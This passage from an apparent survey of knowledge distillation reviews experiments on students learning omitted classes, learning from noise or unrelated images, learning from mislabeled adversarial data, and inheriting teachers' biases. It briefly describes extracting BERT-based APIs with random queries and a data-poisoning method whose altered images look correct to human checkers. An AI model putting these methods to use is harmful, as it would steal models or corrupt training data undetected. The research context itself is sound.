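Hinton and colleagues chose both offsets to give the best performance on the test set, so the corrected figures are best cases. This probably matters little for the missing 3, because fitting one number to 10,000 images leaves little room for overfitting, and the uncorrected 87% involves no offset. It matters more for the student that saw only 7s and 8s, because its offset changed the outcome for more than a third of the test images. An engineer with only 7s and 8s could not have arrived at the offset of 7.6, which divides the odds of a 7 or 8 against any other digit by about 2,000.

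*MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”* (2026), an online reproduction, chose the offset without using the test labels. It set the student's average probability for 3 equal to the frequency of 3s in the full training set, about 10.2%. The student's accuracy on test 3s rose from 91.88% to 97.82%, compared with 97.43% for the teacher, a difference of four images. This offset was also close to the one that gave the best overall accuracy. The method still requires a sample of images that includes 3s and an estimate of how common they are, but it doesn't require labels identifying the 3s.

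The student in this reproduction recognized about 43% of the 3s after one pass through the transfer set and 92% after twenty. That fits the idea that training steepens the slope only gradually, although a single run isn't enough to establish it.

Foffano, Patil and Scholman got a similar result without any correction in *The Reproduction of “Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network”*, a master's course project at Delft. They counted 141 errors, 82 of them on 3s. The most useful control comes from a blogger's January 2025 reimplementation of Hinton and colleagues, which also trained a student without 3s on hard labels alone. That student reached 88.82% accuracy overall, just below the 89.9% maximum for a model that never answers 3. The distilled student reached 98.69%, so it recognized at least 87% of the 3s, even if all its errors were on them.

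| Experiment | Targets | Temperature | 3s correct, no offset | 3s correct, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and colleagues | Soft and probably hard | Not stated | 86.8% | 98.6% |
| *MNIST distillation with omitted digit “3”* | Soft | 20 | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| Foffano and colleagues | Soft and hard | 20 | 91.9% | None tried |
| January 2025 reimplementation | Soft and hard | 4 | At least 87% | None tried |

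The reproductions are informal, but they used different temperatures, losses and training methods, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on a lucky choice of settings. However, they all removed the same digit from the same dataset.

### Missing classes in photographs

The effect is much weaker for photographs. In *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2024), Ye, Hamidi and colleagues removed five of CIFAR-10's ten classes of small photographs from a student's transfer set. With an ordinary teacher, the student's accuracy on all five was zero. On CIFAR-100, they removed between 5 and 50 classes, and accuracy on the missing ones ranged from 0.16% to 2.70%, where random guessing would give 1%.

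They then fine-tuned the teacher so that its outputs varied more between images of the same class. Accuracy on the missing CIFAR-100 classes rose to between 22% and 33%, and accuracy on one missing CIFAR-10 class reached 84%. Accuracy on the classes the student had seen barely changed.

A student can't learn which cats look like dogs from a teacher that gives nearly the same output for every photograph of a cat. Label smoothing harmed teachers in a similar way in the experiments described earlier. But a student with zero accuracy on the missing classes may still have learned something about them. In the worked example, the student got the real 3 wrong although its ranking was correct. The fine-tuned teacher may have helped partly by giving the missing classes more probability overall, which would raise their biases. Testing the original students with a bias correction would help separate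 these explanations.

### Subclasses that the teacher invents

In a two-class task, a teacher's soft target contains only one independent number per image. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020) avoided this limit in *Subclass Distillation* by making the teacher learn its own subclasses within each class.

Müller and colleagues use a teacher that, for $c$ classes with $s$ subclasses each, computes $c \times s$ logits and puts them all through one softmax. The probability of a class is the sum of its subclass probabilities, and the ordinary labels supervise only this sum. That loss allows the teacher to use one subclass and ignore the rest, so they added a second loss that penalizes similar patterns of logits for different images. The student then learns to match all the subclass probabilities.

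They tested this on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer; and dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. They trained the teacher only on the group labels, yet its ten subclasses largely corresponded to the original classes. With the best pairing of subclasses to classes, the teacher classified 64.6% of images correctly, averaged over three runs. Without the second loss, accuracy was 39.3%. Choosing randomly among the five classes in the correct group would give 20%.

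The student learned these divisions too. The best of the three teachers scored 70.2% on the ten classes, and its student scored 68.3% without ever seeing the labels for those classes. The student also became better at the original task of telling the two groups apart.

| Training of the student | Accuracy on the two groups |
|---|---|
| Group labels only | 89.1% |
| Ordinary distillation | 90.1% |
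| Subclass distillation | 91.4% |
| Labels for all ten original classes | 91.3% |

Subclass distillation helped less where the data had no such clear structure. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled by sex, it cut the student's error from 2.05% to 1.70%, compared with 1.83% for ordinary distillation. Some of the teacher's subclasses corresponded to features such as blond hair. On a very large dataset of advertisement clicks, the two methods reached the same accuracy, but subclass distillation reached it faster. It was more accurate only when Müller and colleagues reduced the student's data to a tenth.

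Their last experiment resembles the one with the missing 3. They divided the handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and trained a teacher with five subclasses per group. They then applied a separate softmax to each group's logits, which removed the teacher's prediction of which group an image belonged to. The student received no group labels, only the relative probabilities within each group. It still classified digits by group with an error of 2.06%, compared with 1.57% for a student trained on the actual labels.

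Müller and colleagues called this surprising. A likely explanation is that, for an image of a 4, the teacher puts most of its probability within 0–4 on one subclass but spreads its probability within 5–9 more evenly. The student needs one large logit to match the more concentrated distribution, so its largest logit tends to fall in the correct group. The loss doesn't require this, because adding a constant to all five logits in a group leaves that group's probabilities unchanged.

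### Whether the class was ever hidden

One can object that the student still received information about 3s. The experiment withheld pictures of 3s, but the student had an output for 3, and each of the roughly 54,000 images in its transfer set came with a target for that output, based on how much the image resembled a 3.

As a much simpler case, suppose that a classifier has only two training examples and averages their labels at the midpoint between them. One example has probabilities of 0.6, 0 and 0.4 for classes A, B and C, and the other has 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the classifier assigns the midpoint to C, even though C is not the most likely class for either example. In *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning*, Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2020) used soft labels in a similar way to separate $N$ classes with fewer than $N$ examples.

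The objection is right that the information reaches the student through the soft targets. Each one has an entry for 3, so the experiment is no evidence that a student can learn about something absent from its targets. It does show that removing a class from the inputs and the hard labels doesn't keep the student from learning it, so deleting every image of a 3 wouldn't stop the student from recognizing 3s.

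The objection also makes the result less mysterious. In the linear case that Phuong and Lampert analyzed, enough soft labels determine all of the teacher's weights, whichever classes the inputs come from. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) found that with enough soft labels a student can sometimes match its teacher on every possible input, even when the teacher has memorized random labels. Soft labels on pictures of 2s, 5s and 8s may similarly determine most of the teacher's behavior on 3s.

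A stricter test would also remove the entry for 3 from the targets, but then the student would have no output for "3". Later experiments on subliminal learning solved this problem by training students only on extra outputs that don't correspond to any class, then testing them on the ordinary class outputs.

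## Distillation on random, unrelated and wrongly labelled inputs

The student that never saw a 3 still trained on pictures of other digits. In later experiments, students learned to recognize digits by training only on random static or pictures of clothing.

### Random noise

Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, gave a digit classifier 60,000 images in which every pixel had a random brightness, and trained a smaller student on the resulting soft targets alone. Without training on any images of digits, the student classified 81.62% of the MNIST test images correctly. When the teacher was instead trained on CIFAR-10's photographs, the student's accuracy was only 14.38%, compared with 10% for guessing.

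The digit teacher used all ten classes for the noise images, but unevenly, labeling 29,280 as 8s and 233 as 1s. The CIFAR-10 teacher put 49,971 of 50,000 noise images into a single class, so a student could match nearly all its answers by giving the same one every time.

Nayak and colleagues therefore balanced the transfer set. To collect $N$ images for $C$ classes, they ran candidates through the teacher and kept each one only if its predicted class had fewer than $N/C$ images so far. This requires no labels but can take a very large number of candidates. The teacher assigned only one of the 50,000 noise images to one CIFAR-10 class, and at that rate, finding 5,000 for that class would take about 250 million. The chosen images still look like static to a person, but each presumably contains a faint chance pattern that the teacher responds to, so selecting them puts information about the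 teacher into the transfer set.

They also tried augmentation, which alters the training images, by scaling, rotating, flipping or adding noise. In ordinary training, an alteration must not change the correct label, so a 6 can't be turned upside down. Distillation doesn't have this restriction, because the teacher can compute a new target for the altered image. The table gives the students' test accuracy in percent. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing in the same format as MNIST.

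| Transfer set | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 81.62 | 33.49 | 14.38 | 2.09 |
| Balanced noise | 92.88 | 70.15 | 31.30 | 5.40 |
| Noise with augmentation | 89.01 | 38.37 | 47.50 | 3.30 |
| Balanced noise with augmentation | 95.76 | 74.33 | 67.40 | 18.20 |
| The teacher's own training images | 99.25 | 89.66 | 81.78 | 69.65 |

On CIFAR-10, augmentation helped even more than balancing. Nayak and colleagues attribute this to augmentation adding images to the classes that had few. Enlarging static may also help by turning single pixels into patches, which are more like parts of a photograph.

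The benefit of balancing is harder to isolate when the transfer set contains real photographs. A CIFAR-10 student trained without augmentation on photographs of house numbers reached 40.46% accuracy, and balancing them with the more varied photographs of Tiny ImageNet raised this to 64.90%. But Tiny ImageNet alone, unbalanced, gave 66.94%, and balancing the house numbers with noise gave only 46.77%, so most of the improvement came from adding more suitable photographs.

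### Pictures of something else

Menghani and Ravi (2019), in *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, used the term "blind distillation" for training a student only on inputs from outside the teacher's dataset. To explain why this might work, they gave the example of a teacher trained to recognize dog breeds. It will rate an Arctic wolf as more like a husky than like most other breeds, so a student can learn something about huskies from a picture of a wolf.

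Their digit teacher was 99.5% accurate, and a student trained on its outputs for Fashion-MNIST images reached 96.2% on digits. A CIFAR-10 student trained on CIFAR-100 images reached 79.5%, compared with 84.73% for its teacher. The two CIFAR datasets have no classes in common, but both consist of small color photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, so this is an easier test than learning digits from clothing.

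The results of the clothing experiment also depended on how similar the teacher and student were. Some networks were convolutional, which means they apply the same small filters across the whole image, and others were fully connected, without this built-in structure. A fully connected student reached 84% accuracy with a fully connected teacher but only 68.6% with a convolutional one, even though the convolutional teacher was more accurate. Menghani and Ravi suspected that the two types of network extract different features from an image. Further distillation on real digits brought both students to about 98%, so the mismatch mattered mainly when the inputs were unrelated to the task.

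*What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (Frank and Davis, 2024) compared many more transfer sets, each with at most 50,000 images. Some contained photographs, and others contained noise, randomly arranged colored shapes, or abstract patterns drawn by small graphics programs called shaders. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ResNet18 students for three of the teachers. The Pets dataset contains images of cat and dog breeds.

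| Transfer set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own training images | 95.98 | 78.35 | 86.80 |
| Shader patterns | 94.02 | 73.27 | 72.59 |
| Colored shapes | 92.08 | 66.02 | 42.19 |
| Noise | 69.24 | 22.09 | 3.43 |
| Photographs of aircraft | 11.39 | 23.01 | 6.49 |

For the CIFAR-10 student, photographs of aircraft were far worse than noise. The teacher assigned almost all of them to the same few classes. Frank and Davis measured this by taking the entropy of the teacher's predicted class frequencies and dividing it by its maximum, so a score of 1 means the teacher predicted every class equally often. The aircraft scored 0.116 and the shader patterns 0.939. When Frank and Davis altered the aircraft photographs slightly to push them across the teacher's class boundaries, the student's accuracy rose from 11.39% to 88.14%.

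The images must vary within each predicted class as well as be balanced across classes. Without augmentation, the student trained on shader patterns reached only 31.84%. Frank and Davis compare this to recording a signal, which can't be reconstructed from too few samples. A student needs examples from every region where the teacher behaves differently, and the teacher's own training data covers those regions most efficiently.

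Diversity doesn't require many pictures, however. In *The Augmented Image Prior*, Asano and Saeed (2021) made a transfer set from one large photograph of a city street by cropping, rotating, shearing and recoloring it. The teacher recognized the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 69.5% accuracy. A larger student with random starting weights reached 69.0%, although almost none of those classes appear in the street scene. A narrower student, still larger than the teacher, reached 66.2%. When Asano and Saeed used crops of an image of pure noise instead, accuracy stayed at 0.1%, the same as guessing.

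Asano and Saeed plotted a CIFAR-10 student's internal activations and found that the crops clustered in the center, with real test photographs around the outside. The student was often more confident about the photographs than about anything in its training set. Asano and Saeed suggest that the student learned many separate features from the crops, and that a real object triggers them all at once. The student that recognized 3s after training on 2s, 5s and 8s probably did so for the same reason.

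On ImageNet, much of this result came from the probabilities the teacher gave to wrong answers. When the student received only the teacher's top answer for each crop, its accuracy fell from 69.0% to 43.8%. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowered a student's accuracy only from 93.32% to 91.89%. Hard labels on crops of an unrelated photograph can therefore still transfer a skill, but they transfer much less of it when there are a thousand classes.

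### Counting queries

In the linear case that Phuong and Lampert analyzed, as many soft labels as the inputs have dimensions are almost always enough to determine the teacher's weights $w$, and it makes no difference what those inputs depict. If the inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$ and the teacher's logits for them form a list $z$, then

$$z = Xw, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w = X^{-1}z$$

provided that the inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Random noise satisfies this condition almost certainly.

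Suppose a linear teacher takes two-dimensional inputs, and its logit is 1 for the input (1, 1) and 4 for the input (2, 1). The equations $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and $2w_1 + w_2 = 4$ have only one solution, $w = (3, -2)$, which gives the teacher's logit for every other input. If the teacher also adds a constant, one more query is enough to find it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the soft targets for 785 noise images would determine a linear digit classifier's outputs on all images, including real digits.

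The argument depends on soft targets rather than hard labels. It also depends on a linear teacher, because a linear teacher's outputs on one set of queries determine its outputs on all others.

Most deep networks are only piecewise linear. A typical hidden unit computes $\max(0, w^\top x + b)$, which is zero whenever the sum inside is negative. If a unit responds only to fur and every query is static, its output is always zero, and the teacher's answers contain no information about the unit's weights beyond the fact that it stayed off. Someone copying the teacher would need inputs that switch the unit on, not more static.

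Deep networks also have far more weights to determine. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million, while a CIFAR-10 soft target has nine independent numbers, so 50,000 images provide only 450,000 equations. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues made a similar point in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) using the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a type of model can label in every possible way. Identifying an arbitrary classifier takes at least as many points as its VC dimension, which is roughly the number of input features for a linear classifier but can exceed the size of the training set for a deep network. They also cite Milli and colleagues, who failed to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its predictions on random Gaussian inputs.

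These counts are for worst cases, and a student can be accurate without recovering every weight. Frank and Davis trained CIFAR-10 students on equal numbers of noise images and shader patterns. The student trained on noise reached 69% accuracy and the one trained on shader patterns reached 94%, so the number of queries can't explain the gap. The shader patterns have lines, corners and textures, which probably activate many more of the teacher's units.

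Noise is a poor probe for photograph classifiers because noise images are very similar to each other when measured over more than a few pixels. If each pixel's brightness is uniformly random between 0 and 1, its standard deviation is 0.29. The average over a 32 × 32 image has a standard deviation of only 0.29/32, or about 0.009, so about 95% of noise images have an average brightness between 0.48 and 0.52. Real photographs range from nearly black to nearly white. The same averaging happens for any feature that adds up many pixels, so the teacher receives almost the same input each time.

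A student that already has useful features depends less on its transfer set. Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied language models by querying them with random sequences of words, combined with some task-specific rules. The tasks included question answering and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The queries did not need to be grammatical or meaningful, and a few hundred dollars' worth of them could extract a model that performed only slightly worse than the original.

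This attack assumes that the attacker and the victim both fine-tune a large pretrained language model such as BERT. Krishna and colleagues say that only the shift to pretrained models made it feasible. A pretrained student already represents words and grammar, so all it probably has to learn from the victim's answers to nonsense inputs is how the victim uses those representations for one task. An image student that starts from random weights must also learn its features from the transfer set.

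### Labels that look wrong

A network can also learn a task from examples that all appear to have the wrong label. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) built such a dataset from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. For example, they might adjust the pixels in a photograph of a dog until a trained classifier classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". To a person, the picture still shows a dog, so the label looks wrong. They trained new networks on these pictures and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

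| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, same wrong label for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the more demanding test. When every dog is labelled "cat" in training, a network can learn to predict "cat" from a dog's visible shape, but it will then misclassify dogs in the test. The networks could only reach 43.7% by learning from the invisible changes.

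Ilyas and colleagues concluded that these changes contain real information about the classes. With two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature $f$ as useful if it correlates with the label, and as robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary could make:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

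A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It could be a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats. People don't notice the texture, and a small change to the image can add or erase it. On this account, the altered photograph of a dog contains cat features, and its label is wrong only by human standards.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that small alterations can also slightly strengthen ordinary visible features. He attributed to such features at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random wrong labels. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that this could happen but said they had designed the dataset with consistent wrong labels to rule it out, since the visible features in that dataset point to the wrong answer.

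Wallace (2019) gave a different explanation in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. The wrong labels came from a trained classifier, so training on them could be an indirect form of distillation. To show that the alterations weren't necessary, he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, to a test accuracy of 63.1%, and had it label the 50,000 training images. He then discarded the correctly labeled images and trained a new network from random weights on the other 18,768, which were unaltered and wrongly labeled. The new network reached 49.7% on the test set.

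Wallace also labeled Fashion-MNIST images with a digit classifier's top predictions, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained on these labels classified 91.04% of real digits correctly, and 94.5% after he matched the clothing images' brightness and contrast to MNIST's. Menghani and Ravi got 96.2% with soft targets on the same pair of datasets. The networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the hard labels preserved most of the information useful for training the student.

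Engstrom and colleagues, who include the original team, accepted Wallace's results but argued that the results supported their own explanation. Suppose a mediocre classifier associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse in a meadow "frog". A student trained on this mistake learns the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. Engstrom and colleagues called this "feature distillation" and argued that it works only if the features are useful for ordinary photographs. The student can't have just copied the teacher's weights, because their method also worked when the two networks had different architectures.

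They also argued that labels consistent with a classifier aren't always enough to recover it, citing an experiment from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Nakkiran altered each picture so that one network would give the wrong answer while an ensemble of ten others still gave the right one. If $f$ is the target network, $f_i$ are the others, $y$ is the correct class and $t$ the wrong one, he minimized

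$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

With one common limit on the size of the changes, the altered pictures fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary adversarial examples fooled new networks 52.1% of the time. He then repeated the experiment with each class consistently shifted to the same wrong label. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples reached 23.7% accuracy on normal photographs, while one trained on his altered pictures reached 2.5%. The second network had learned the visible pattern instead, and gave the shifted label to 75.9% of test photographs.

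Wallace and the original team therefore disagree more about terminology than about what the student learns. Both accept that a trained classifier's outputs can teach its features to another network through examples that look meaningless or wrong. Wallace showed that this happens even when the images are unaltered. Nakkiran's experiment showed that some alterations reflect useful features of photographs, which other networks also respond to, while others exploit the quirks of a single network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes a similar distinction and calls the second type "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

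Nakkiran's result doesn't show whether a student can inherit such blind spots. He tested the student on unaltered photographs, where the blind spots have no effect. The visible shapes also predicted the training labels very well, so the student could fit them well without learning anything subtler. To find out, one would have to test the student on the altered pictures with the visible cue removed.

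Nakkiran also pointed out that the original experiment implies a way to sabotage training data. An attacker could alter each photograph slightly toward the next class in the list but keep its correct label. A network trained on this data learns to associate the faint features of each class with the name of the class before it. He calculated from the figures of Ilyas and colleagues that the network would assign 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs to the previous class, calling cats birds and dogs deer. A person checking the training data would find nothing wrong with the pictures or the labels.

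## Biases and weaknesses that student classifiers inherit

Nakkiran's experiment did not settle whether a student inherits its own teacher's blind spots. Testing this requires properties that some teachers have and others lack, and researchers have studied three kinds of such properties in classifiers.

A systematic bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as lower accuracy on the faces of one racial group. An inductive bias is a preference among solutions that fit the training data equally well. If every cat in a training set has fur and pointed ears, a network could recognize cats by either feature, and its architecture and training method influence which one it uses. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, for instance with adversarial examples.

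### Separating inheritance from coincidence

A student can share a property with its teacher without having learned it from the teacher. Both may have learned it from the same training data, or distillation itself may produce it whatever the teacher is like. For example, *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) proved for a linear model that distillation exaggerates gradient descent's bias toward certain solutions.

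To rule out these explanations, researchers can train a student of the same size without a teacher and check whether it has the property anyway. They also need to distill a student from a teacher that lacks the property, to test whether distillation itself produces it.

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, made both comparisons for color invariance, the tendency to give the same answer when an image's colors change. They trained a ResNet50 teacher on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered colors, then distilled it into a ResNet18 at temperature 4, using only photographs with normal colors. They then altered the colors of 50,000 other photographs and counted how often each model's answer stayed the same.

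| Model | Same answer after color change |
|---|---|
| Color-invariant teacher | 92.5% |
| Student trained alone | 71.3% |
| Student of an ordinary teacher | 74.0% |
| Student of the color-invariant teacher | 82.1% |

A student distilled from a color-invariant teacher beat a student trained without a teacher by 10.8 points. Distilling from an ordinary teacher gave a gain of 2.7 points, so about 8 of the 10.8 points came from the teacher's color invariance. Soft labels made from the correct answer plus random noise had only a marginal effect.

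The student's training data never included two color versions of the same image, so it did not directly show the teacher's invariance to color. But the training photographs naturally varied in color, and a teacher that ignores color gives targets that depend on other features. A student that relied on color would have trouble matching those targets.

Ojha and colleagues explain the result in terms of decision boundaries, the surfaces where a classifier switches from one answer to another. A soft target indicates roughly how far an image lies from the teacher's boundary, and many of these distances together restrict where the student's boundary can be, even far from the training images. They tested this with a teacher that had seen digits on both plain and colored backgrounds. Students trained only on plain digits, at temperature 8, classified 91.8% of the colored ones correctly, compared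 with 72.9% for students without a teacher. On colored digits, the overlap between the student's and teacher's decision regions rose from 0.42 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Adversarial weaknesses

To test for inherited blind spots, Ojha and colleagues altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs to fool the teacher. They used the teacher's gradients to adjust the pixels in five small steps, each in the direction that increased the teacher's loss. They kept the images that fooled the teacher, about 85%, and tested the students on them. The table gives the percentage of these images that also fooled each student.

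| Teacher | Student | Trained alone | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ResNet18 | 44.2 | 52.0 |
| VGG19 | VGG11 | 62.3 | 69.7 |
| VGG19 | ResNet18 | 36.2 | 43.0 |
| ViT | ResNet18 | 21.9 | 21.6 |

Many of these images also fool students trained without a teacher, so they exploit weaknesses common to different networks. Distillation added about 7 or 8 percentage points when teacher and student were both convolutional, but nothing when the teacher was a ViT, a transformer that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another.

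The distilled students' extra weakness was mostly specific to images designed to fool their teacher. Ojha and colleagues also attacked the VGG11 students with images designed to fool an unrelated ResNet18. These images fooled the distilled student 70.5% of the time and the student trained alone 69.0% of the time, a much smaller gap than with the teacher's images. The extra weakness also appeared in distilled students that were no more accurate than the student trained alone, so distillation can transfer traits even when it doesn't improve accuracy.

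These averages come from only two students per setting, but the effect recurred on CIFAR-100 with three other pairs of convolutional networks, where distillation raised the fooling rate by 7 to 17 points.

### Preferences for shape, position and word order

Convolutional networks tend to recognize objects by texture more than by shape. Researchers measure this preference with images that combine, for example, a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. The shape bias is the share of a model's correct answers that follow the shape.

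Ojha and colleagues used a teacher trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture an unreliable cue for classification. The teacher's shape bias was 0.81, compared with 0.21 for a ResNet18 trained without a teacher. Distillation on ordinary photographs raised the student's shape bias to 0.26 with a low weight on the soft loss and to 0.50 with a high weight. The higher weight also cut the student's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%.

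*Transferring Inductive Biases through Knowledge Distillation* (Abnar, Dehghani and Zuidema, 2020) examines whether a student can benefit from an inductive bias that its own architecture lacks. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image, so it still recognizes a digit after it moves, whereas a fully connected network usually fails. Abnar and colleagues trained both types on ordinary MNIST digits and tested them on shifted and rescaled ones. The distilled students learned only from soft targets, at temperature 5.

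| Network | Ordinary digits | Rescaled | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, trained alone | 98.5% | 79.4% | 37.3% |
| Fully connected, fully connected teacher | 98.5% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| Fully connected, convolutional teacher | 98.8% | 90.4% | 51.0% |
| Convolutional, trained alone | 99.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% |

The fully connected teacher, used as a control, accounts for about 2 of the 14 points gained on shifted digits and about 4 of the 11 gained on rescaled ones. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the teacher being convolutional, although the student still performed far worse than that teacher on shifted digits.

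Abnar and colleagues describe this as transferring the effect of an inductive bias. The student's architecture does not change, so the student would presumably lose the advantage if retrained from scratch on labels.

The other experiment used small language models. An LSTM processes a sentence one word at a time and compresses the words into a limited memory, whereas a transformer can access all the earlier words at once. LSTMs were better than transformers at choosing between singular and plural verbs when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. A transformer trained alone got 91.9% of these choices right, a transformer student of a small LSTM got 93.2%, and a transformer student of another transformer got 89.6%, all at temperature 1.

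The LSTM's student became slightly worse at predicting words in general. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 57.5 to 59.1. The student improved only where its teacher's architecture has an advantage, so better training overall can't easily explain the improvement.

Similar effects may help image transformers. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) found that a transformer student did better with a convolutional teacher than with a transformer teacher. It suggested that the student probably inherited the convolutional inductive bias, but acknowledged that this is hard to establish formally. *Co-advise* (2021) reported that a teacher's inductive bias mattered more to the student than its accuracy. *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (2026) tested the idea more directly and found that scrambling a convolutional teacher's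 spatial grid made the transfer collapse.

Transfer in the opposite direction seems harder. Ojha and colleagues' ViT teacher had a shape bias of 0.62, but its convolutional student's bias stayed at about 0.2. In Abnar and colleagues' experiment, convolutional students of fully connected teachers still classified 97.6% of shifted digits correctly. A strong inductive bias in the student's architecture can apparently outweigh the teacher's influence.

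### Unequal accuracy across groups

A teacher can also make a student less fair. Ojha and colleagues trained a classifier to identify gender in FairFace, a set of photographs labeled by race and gender. The teacher was trained on 24,000 images, with none from one of the seven racial groups, and it performed relatively poorly on that group. The student's 3,850 images included 2,000 from that group, and when trained without a teacher, the student was about equally accurate on all seven. Distillation on the same 3,850 images raised the student's overall accuracy but helped least on the group missing from the teacher's data.

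Comparison with the undistilled student shows that distillation caused the disparity. But Ojha and colleagues did not report results for a student of a fair teacher, so the experiment can't show how much of the disparity came from this teacher's bias. Some of it may have come from distillation itself, which can distribute its benefits unevenly even with an ordinary teacher.

In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) distilled a ResNet34 into another ResNet34 on ImageNet. Compared with training on labels alone, average accuracy rose by 0.4 points, but average accuracy on the ten worst classes fell by 2.6 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst class rose by 3.3 points when all classes were equally common and fell by 1.5 points when some were rare. Rarity alone doesn't predict harm, because accuracy on the worst class rose by 4.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with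 rare classes.

Lukasik and colleagues traced the harm to classes on which the teacher was confidently wrong. They also distilled random forests (ensembles of decision trees) on UCI Adult, a census dataset. Overall accuracy rose by 3.1 points, but accuracy fell by 5.9 points for Asian men and 2.4 points for Black women. To remedy this, they reduced the teacher's influence on the groups it modeled poorly.

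### When distillation reduces a bias

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, found that distillation often made students fairer. They used two measures. The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions. If a model labels 50% of young faces and 40% of older ones as smiling, the difference is 10 points. The equalized odds difference compares errors instead. It takes the gap between groups in true-positive rates and the gap in false-positive rates, and reports the larger:

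$$\mathrm{EOD} = \max(\Delta \mathrm{TPR}, \Delta \mathrm{FPR})$$

The classifiers had to detect smiles in CelebA's celebrity photographs, toxic posts in HateXplain, and shapes in Trifeature, a synthetic dataset in which color stands in for a demographic group. The table gives equalized odds differences in percentage points, and lower values are fairer.

| Dataset and groups | Teacher | Student alone | Distilled, temperature 1 | Distilled, temperature 9 |
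|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, age | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| HateXplain, gender | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 1.28 |
| HateXplain, race | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 2.99 |
| Trifeature, color | 0.00 | 2.81 | 1.67 | 1.08 |

Students generally became fairer as the temperature rose to about 10. The trend did not hold at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the soft targets are almost uniform.

In every row, the teacher was fairer than the student trained alone, so the students may have inherited their fairness. Or softer targets may reduce disparities regardless of the teacher. Distilling an unfair teacher at the same temperatures would help separate the two explanations. If students inherit their teacher's fairness, a higher temperature should then make the student less fair.

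Some students appeared fairer than their teachers on demographic parity, but that measure can be misleading here. The Trifeature teacher made no errors and still had a demographic parity difference of 3.64, because the groups differed slightly. One student misclassified about 7% of the images but had a difference of 3.10, because its mistakes happened to bring the groups' prediction rates closer together.

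Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's per-class results support inheritance more directly. They distilled a ResNet50 into a ResNet18 on ImageNet. At temperature 2, the distilled student's relative accuracy differed significantly from the teacher's on 314 of the 1,000 classes and from the undistilled student's on 77. At temperature 10, it differed from the teacher's on only 86 classes and from the undistilled student's on 408. The counts of 77 and 86 are close to the roughly 50 classes that a test at the 5% level would flag by chance if there were no difference.

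More recent studies have found effects in both directions. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) examined teachers trained to avoid misleading shortcuts, such as judging a bird by its background. On CelebA, Waterbirds and two text datasets, students relied on shortcuts more than their teachers did, especially when teacher and student differed greatly in size. Distilled students also had a larger accuracy gap between ordinary and difficult test examples than students trained without a teacher. On the text datasets, this was mainly because they improved on ordinary examples, while their accuracy on difficult ones changed by at most about a point.

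*Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) audited a distilled model on UCI Adult. The equalized odds difference fell from 0.093 to 0.080 between women and men but rose from 0.431 to 0.490 across racial groups. Some of those groups may have had as few as 20 test cases, so a few predictions could have caused the increase. The audit also had no undistilled student for comparison, so the cause of either change is uncertain.

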